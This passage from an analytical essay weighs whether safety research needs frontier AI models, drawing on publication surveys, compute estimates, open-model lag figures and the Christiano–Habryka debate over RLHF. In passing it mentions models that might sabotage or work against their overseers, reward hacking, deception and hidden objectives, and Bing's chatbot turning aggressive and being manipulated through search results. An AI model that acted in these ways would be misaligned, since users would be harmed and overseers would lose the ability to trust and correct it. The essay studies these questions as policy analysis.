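Scores varied widely between kinds of research. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Of the papers on evaluations, which test what models can and will do, 62.5% scored 3. The highest share of 4s, 8.9%, was in research on controlling and monitoring models that might work against their overseers, where safeguards against sabotage are hard to test on models too weak to attempt it.

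The rule of credit matters less for theorems and for measurements of the newest model. A theorem needs no frontier model under the rules of statement or demonstration, and it can't be validated on one in any obvious sense. A measurement of what the newest model does needs that model under every rule, because the measurement is the contribution. The techniques in the case table fall between these extremes, since someone can show that they work on one model and someone else can then do the same on a better one.

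Dependence on frontier models has not kept growing as the models have advanced. The share of papers scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, probably because chat models had become good enough to be useful in experiments. That share has barely changed since. The share scoring 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

The survey also recorded researchers' access to models. Of 330 papers with usable information, 64.2% used both open and closed models, 25.8% used only open models, and 8.2% used only closed models that anyone could query. Six papers (1.8%) relied entirely on a company's internal models. Among the highly cited papers, the share using both open and closed models was higher, at 72.0%. Most of this research therefore used models that outsiders could download or pay to query.

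### The same split in pretraining

Research on pretraining shows a similar split, and the computing power involved is easier to measure there. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. To study whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of better methods, he estimated the total used by the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation.

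About half the entries needed no more compute than GPT-2's training. The Transformer came from experiments that ran on one machine with eight graphics cards and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining. The entry that used the most compute, a method for predicting several fragments of text at once, came out four years after GPT-3 and used only about a fifth more than GPT-3's pretraining.

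Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody has to train a model to find out whether the result is as good. Testing them can still require a very large cluster for a short time. If we leave out these nine, fewer than half of the remaining 27 fall within GPT-2's compute budget.

Barnett counts only the introducing papers, and he says himself that validating an innovation at scale may take much more. But he also chose the innovations because they were in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, both close to the frontier when they came out. By the validation rule, all 36 therefore involved a near-frontier model. By the rule of first appearance, about half fitted within GPT-2's budget. (The other half did not necessarily need a frontier model either, since GPT-2's budget was small by the standards of 2022 or 2024.)

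The Transformer shows how one innovation can support both conclusions. In Barnett's catalogue, it is among the innovations that took the least computing power to develop. Sanderson and colleagues classify it as dependent on large amounts of computing power because they go by the scale at which an innovation's largest benefits appear, not the scale at which it was first found. They add that researchers may often find such innovations in small experiments. The two papers don't contradict each other, but a policymaker who read only one could misjudge what a limit on computing power would do.

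Some major innovations took a lot of compute even under the rule of first appearance. One of the two biggest advances in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues was the 2022 correction to the advice on how to divide training compute between model size and data. Barnett estimates that the paper behind it used about 10²³ operations, a third of what GPT-3's pretraining took. The need for large experiments is not surprising, since small ones had helped cause the original mistake.

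Introducing a technique can take a similar amount of compute to validating it. The catalogue has two entries for a way of training models to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage. The paper that introduced it in 2022 used 6.6 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek's validation two years later used 8.6 × 10²², about 30% more. The first paper came from a company and was already a large experiment, so this case doesn't fit the usual pattern of a small experiment followed by a much larger test.

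Barnett also found that the computing power used to develop new innovations, excluding those that needed a negligible amount, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, still a tenth to a hundredth of what it took to train the frontier models of 2025. His catalogue leaves out RLHF and all other post-training methods, where experiments usually need less computing power.

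### Biases that favour the frontier

The survey's figures for influential research depend on citations, which favour companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

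Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that generative AI papers from five companies averaged 78 citations, while those from six universities averaged 22. They note that the comparison ignores originality, and that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies apply and refine. Their data also appear to leave out InstructGPT, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total in their data, 17,709, by almost three quarters. A citation count that depends this heavily on the most famous validation paper in alignment is close to being a rule for assigning credit, and it favours validators.

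This bias explains only part of the survey's result. Laboratories were involved in 52% of the highly cited papers. If laboratory papers and other papers in that group had scored as they usually do, about 42% of the group would have needed the frontier or benefited from stronger models. The actual figure is 55.2%, so something else must be raising it. Stronger models may lead to better research, or people may prefer to cite work on the models they use. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

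Researchers with plenty of computing power also have little reason to find out how little they need. Barnett expects that under tight limits they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. In their paper on recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories already work, to some extent, on making better use of small training runs. The record shows what people used when large models were available, and some of the help those models gave may have been convenient but not necessary.

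### Biases that hide the need for it

The survey also has biases in the opposite direction. It covers only published research, and the work most dependent on frontier models is likely to happen inside the companies that own them. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several reasons a laboratory might withhold safety results, including competition, the time publishing takes, the danger of spreading harmful information and the risk of contaminating future training data. Its evidence that companies do this is limited and anecdotal. Strauss and colleagues found some signs that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, but this could also reflect a move from research to products.

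If companies had 39 unpublished results that all depended on frontier access, the share of contributions that depend on it would rise from 2.7% to 10%. That many is quite possible, given how many people they employ. Raising the share to half would take about 450 such results, nearly as many as all the contributions the survey scored. So the true share could easily be several times 2.7%, but it is unlikely that most contributions depend on frontier access.

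Unreported failures are harder to correct for. Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, so each innovation took more resources to find than the catalogue suggests. In the survey, a technique that worked in a small experiment but hasn't been tried on a larger model scores a 2, even if it would fail there. In the earlier hypothetical, 27 of the 35 techniques that passed the small test would have failed at scale. If each of those 27 led to a paper, the survey would count them all as safety contributions that needed only small models.

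The survey would also miss the two techniques that failed the small test but would have worked at scale, although they are the clearest cases of research that needs a large model.

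## Does credit settle whether safety researchers need frontier models?

People draw opposite strategic lessons from the history of alignment techniques. The critics' argument, written out in steps, is:

1. Alignment techniques originate on small models.
2. Inventing a technique is the scarce step.
3. So access to frontier models is not what holds safety research back.

The companies' argument is:

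1. A technique counts only once someone has validated it at scale.
2. Validation needs access to a frontier model.
3. Other organisations would not do it, or not in time.
4. So organisations that care about safety should build frontier models.

Few people state either argument this simply, and validating methods is only one of Anthropic's four reasons for working on large models. But the simple versions make it clear that a rule for assigning credit can support only the first premise of each argument. Someone could give InstructGPT's team all the credit for RLHF and still think that nobody needs to build another model for the sake of safety.

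### Is invention the scarce step?

Most alignment techniques so far originated on small models, with Constitutional AI as the main exception. This may be less true of future techniques. Christiano expects most effective safety work to come from people working with systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those systems will show the more interesting kinds of reward hacking and deception. A critic could answer that small models improve too, so a technique invented in 2028 might start on a model that is small for 2028 but more capable than anything available now.

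The claim about scarcity is harder to defend. Invention is the scarce step if more inventing would produce more working techniques. RLHF does not seem to fit that description, because the basic idea had been in print since 2011. People lacked a reason to believe in it. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He considered using simulated feedback for the 2017 experiments, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. A small experiment changed minds, which supports the case for small models but is not evidence that ideas were scarce.

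DPO fits the critics' argument much better. Its ingredients had been available for years before the Stanford group combined them, and others scaled the method up within months. Debate is the opposite case, since it still lacks a convincing test. No general rule about who deserves credit could have predicted that invention would be the slow step for DPO and validation the slow step for debate.

Even if invention is scarce, access to frontier models may be scarce too. Suppose researchers come up with ten promising methods a year but can test only three at scale. Another ten ideas of the same quality would add almost nothing. AI agents that can try dozens of methods on small models, as Anthropic's did in 2026, make such a backlog more likely.

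### Would somebody else have done it?

The companies' argument depends most on its claim that others would not validate the techniques. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports work on AI risk, argued about a very similar question in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. Habryka thought Christiano's work on RLHF had sped up AI by making models more profitable, and Christiano defended the work against that charge.

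Christiano thought RLHF was inevitable. He believed that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no ties to Christiano's, and he did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

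Schulman later supported part of Christiano's account. In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had moved his team to language models after GPT-3, and that plenty of people were already thinking about chat. Google had published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. This makes some sort of chatbot look inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that RLHF was, since he described Google's systems as more like base models specialised for chat.

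They also disagreed about whether supervised fine-tuning would have worked as well. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had just trained it on good conversations. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained by supervised fine-tuning and another trained by RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. Habryka replied that RLHF gives finer control, including over the embarrassing remarks that had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

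A few weeks later, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and it became aggressive towards some users. Habryka took this as a test of his view, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in a way that OpenAI's supervised model did not. The chatbot could also read search results, which gave people another way to manipulate it. These differences make Bing poor evidence for either side. The episode still shows why a modest average difference may understate RLHF's value to a company, which loses more from a few disastrous answers than it gains from many slightly better ones.

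Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said outsiders could have got fairly close if GPT-3.5 had been available to fine-tune, but not with one round of training on answers written by people. Even high-quality human answers are hard for a model to fit perfectly. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, which would have taken a lot of work and which he said looks more like reinforcement learning. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, slides that go with his textbook, Lambert treats supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as complementary. Supervised fine-tuning remains the foundation, and reinforcement learning adds feedback that contrasts whole responses.

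Habryka at first called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he gave it at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Christiano pointed to other causes. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public had not noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. GPT-3.5 was also a considerably better model. Schulman's interview supports Christiano's view. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning, which Schulman thought would have come fairly close to ChatGPT if someone had given it a chat interface. Since that model did not become a sensation, RLHF was not enough by itself, though it may still have been necessary.

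Christiano has the stronger argument about whether RLHF would have been adopted. But neither of them could show how long adoption would have taken, and the companies' argument depends on that.

### What the speed-up was worth

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the numbers. Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable. But Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his estimate meant an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano then guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the money that followed ChatGPT went more directly towards that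 goal.

If RLHF deserves half of this, its share is half a week to two weeks by Christiano's estimate and four to eight weeks by Habryka's. These are guesses by two well-informed people, and neither used a detailed model.

If someone else would soon have done the work, both its benefits and its harms are smaller. For example, if companies would have adopted RLHF a year later anyway, the early work added only a year of better-behaved models and a year of more profitable ones. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF research both as important because it might not happen otherwise and as harmless because it would happen anyway.

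Christiano argued that the two effects came at different times. His team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, so researchers could start earlier on harder problems. Companies would have adopted it once it was profitable. This is a good answer, but he weakened it by conceding that most of the follow-up work could have waited for models better than GPT-3. The head start therefore helped safety less than he had expected.

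His concession weakens the critics' argument too, because those ideas were no use until better models arrived. It helps the companies less than it might seem to, because researchers who are waiting for a better model need somebody to build it but don't have to build it themselves.

### Other ways to reach a large model

Validating a technique at scale requires a frontier model by definition, but the people who test the technique can be different from the people who built the model. The cheapest arrangement is for a company to sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 when Tan's group tested inoculation prompting. The company decides which models to offer and which kinds of training to allow, and it can withdraw the service. Resident evaluators of the sort Amodei proposed would see more than fine-tuning customers do, but the company would still set the terms of their access.

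Fellowships are another way for a researcher's idea to reach a frontier model quickly. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each for four months with a company mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes the method as a key component of the safeguards it put on its models under ASL-3, one of the stricter levels of its safety policy.

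But the fellows mostly don't get special access to that model. In an advertisement for an earlier intake, Anthropic told applicants that they would "primarily use external infrastructure (e.g. open-source models, public APIs)", meaning models that anyone can download or pay to query. The fellowship adds money, advice and a colleague who can take a good result to the people training Claude. This supports the view that much of the research can happen without frontier weights, but it also shows how useful it is to know somebody at a company that has them. Over 35% of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic full time, so the programme also moves outside researchers into the company.

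Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the only option that doesn't require a company's continuing permission. Researchers can fine-tune and inspect them and publish whatever they find, but these models are less capable than frontier models.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are imprecise, and Kimi's uncertainty range is 148 to 159.

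The four-month figure dates from May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025. Other estimates are higher. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, across 17 benchmarks. The lag it found is roughly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones.

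| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The private figure is probably closer to the truth for new kinds of work, because some developers of open models seem to train on material that resembles the public tests. It may be a little too high, though, because testers often keep private questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals.

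These tests also don't fully reflect how people use models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch's index has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek's R1, but the index relies on simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that models learn to use in training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that the leading open model trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyberattacks, where much of the danger lies. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months.

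Open models' lag of four to ten months is short compared with the years RLHF took to reach InstructGPT, though inoculation prompting went from proposal to large-scale run in less time than open models now take to catch up. Open models used to be further behind, and someone who wanted to test RLHF on a model like GPT-3 in early 2022 had far fewer options.

### When a delay of months matters

A delay between inventing a technique and validating it does no harm if the technique is validated before anyone needs it. Suppose a method is ready for testing in January. A frontier company could validate it by March, while outsiders would have to wait for an open model and finish in July. If the first model that needs the method comes out in December, either date is early enough. If that model comes out in May, it will be released without the method unless the company ran the test.

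Building another frontier model can also bring forward the date when people need the method. For a technique that only a frontier model can validate:

time gained = months saved on validation − months by which the need comes sooner

Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, so building a frontier model saves at most about seventeen weeks. Christiano estimates that one release on the scale of ChatGPT shortens the time available by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimates eight to sixteen. Even a loss of sixteen weeks would leave a small gain. But the gain helps only techniques that had to wait for a frontier model, while the loss affects everyone, including people working on theory or small models. A company also releases more than one model. The comparison is very rough, since ChatGPT was unusually influential and a model that stays inside the company may hardly speed anything up.

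Whether the lag will go on mattering depends partly on what it is a lag in. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compared a frontier developer, whose spending on computing grows every year, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the frontier developer's effective computing power grows faster. If it grows by a factor of b each year for the frontier developer and a for the other, starting from C, the gap in performance after t years is:

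gap = P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC)

P converts computing power into performance. If performance has a ceiling, such as 100% on a benchmark, the performance gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the ceiling. If performance has no ceiling and growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow. For example, suppose P is the natural logarithm, and computing power grows twelvefold a year for one developer and threefold for the other. The gap then widens by log 4, or about 1.4, every year.

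Many alignment techniques need a model to have some ability only up to a certain level. Constitutional AI needs a model that can apply a written principle, and once open models do that reliably, their lag behind frontier models stops mattering for that experiment. The harm a model could do may have no such limit. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a test that measures how often a model misbehaves. If the rate halves every year while the harm from each incident triples, the expected harm still rises by 50% a year. An experiment on an open model could show that a technique halves the rate of misbehaviour, but not what the remaining failures look like in a newer model that can do more damage.

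The theory describes the very long run, and real open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. The theory is more useful for deciding which lag to worry about than for predicting a lag.

### The case for building

Published lags understate how far behind outsiders are because they are measured from a model's release. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it the following March. For those seven months, OpenAI's researchers could study a model that occasionally produced amazing answers but also made things up and sometimes became unhinged, while nearly everyone else had only weaker models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If a company withholds a model from release for seven months and open models then take another four to catch up, outsiders who need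 the weights are nearly a year behind.

Builders also learn things that never get published, such as what went wrong while training a large model and which fixes failed. Much of this information is commercially valuable. Anthropic says it generally does not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. A builder can also use a finding immediately, as Anthropic did with inoculation prompting.

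Some problems appear in frontier models first. AISI says that two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. Anyone designing safeguards against those abilities on an open model would have been working on an outdated version of the problem. Anthropic has a further reason to work with frontier models. If alignment turns out to be practically impossible, it sees its role as collecting the evidence and sounding the alarm, which is more useful the earlier it happens.

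The argument is strongest for techniques that don't help sell a product. RLHF and DPO make a product better, so a purely commercial developer has good reason to test them, and Meta did test DPO. Customers don't buy a chatbot because its maker studied its activations or checked that it wasn't hiding an objective. A company whose leaders care about safety might run those tests when its rivals wouldn't. This is a reason to have at least one such developer, but a much weaker reason to add a fourth or fifth, particularly if the existing ones would run an outsider's experiment when asked.

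### The case against building

Acceleration is the main drawback. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. It also reports that Google rushed out its own chatbot in response. Habryka worried less about the weeks of acceleration than about Microsoft and Google racing, because he expected both to be less careful than the existing labs and thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Christiano, who defended RLHF throughout, thought the more serious charge against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped train large language models at all.

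He also offered a partial defence. If researchers had avoided making models useful, people would have gone on underestimating them, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later, once companies realised what their models could do. He thought this cancelled most of the benefit of going slowly. That may be right about RLHF, which makes an existing model easier to use, but it is less obviously right about training a bigger model, which adds new abilities as well as revealing old ones.

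A developer could try to limit acceleration by keeping its models private, as Anthropic did in 2022. But Anthropic began deploying Claude within about a year, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A private model brings in no revenue to help pay for the next one, which costs more.

Much of the case for access rests on techniques that commercial developers would validate themselves. According to Christiano, RLHF, the example companies most like to give, is one of them. If he is right, building a frontier model to validate RLHF sped up a result that was coming anyway. Defenders of building can still point to sparse autoencoders and other work with no commercial market, but the record there is less impressive so far.

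Critics of Anthropic's 2023 statement also argued that the sudden, unpredictable changes it described were a reason not to train the next model yet. They wanted the company to first explain how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and to use what it learned to make predictions about the next model. Anthropic's side could reply that some dangerous behaviour does not exist in current models in any form, so studying them would not reveal it. That reply is strongest where a company can test for the behaviour during training and is prepared to stop.

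There is also a selection problem. Suppose ten organisations each estimate whether building a frontier model would do more good than harm. Their estimates will contain errors, and the organisations that err towards optimism will be the ones that build. An organisation can therefore build a frontier model even when the average estimate is that nobody should, and it will sincerely believe that it is the exception.
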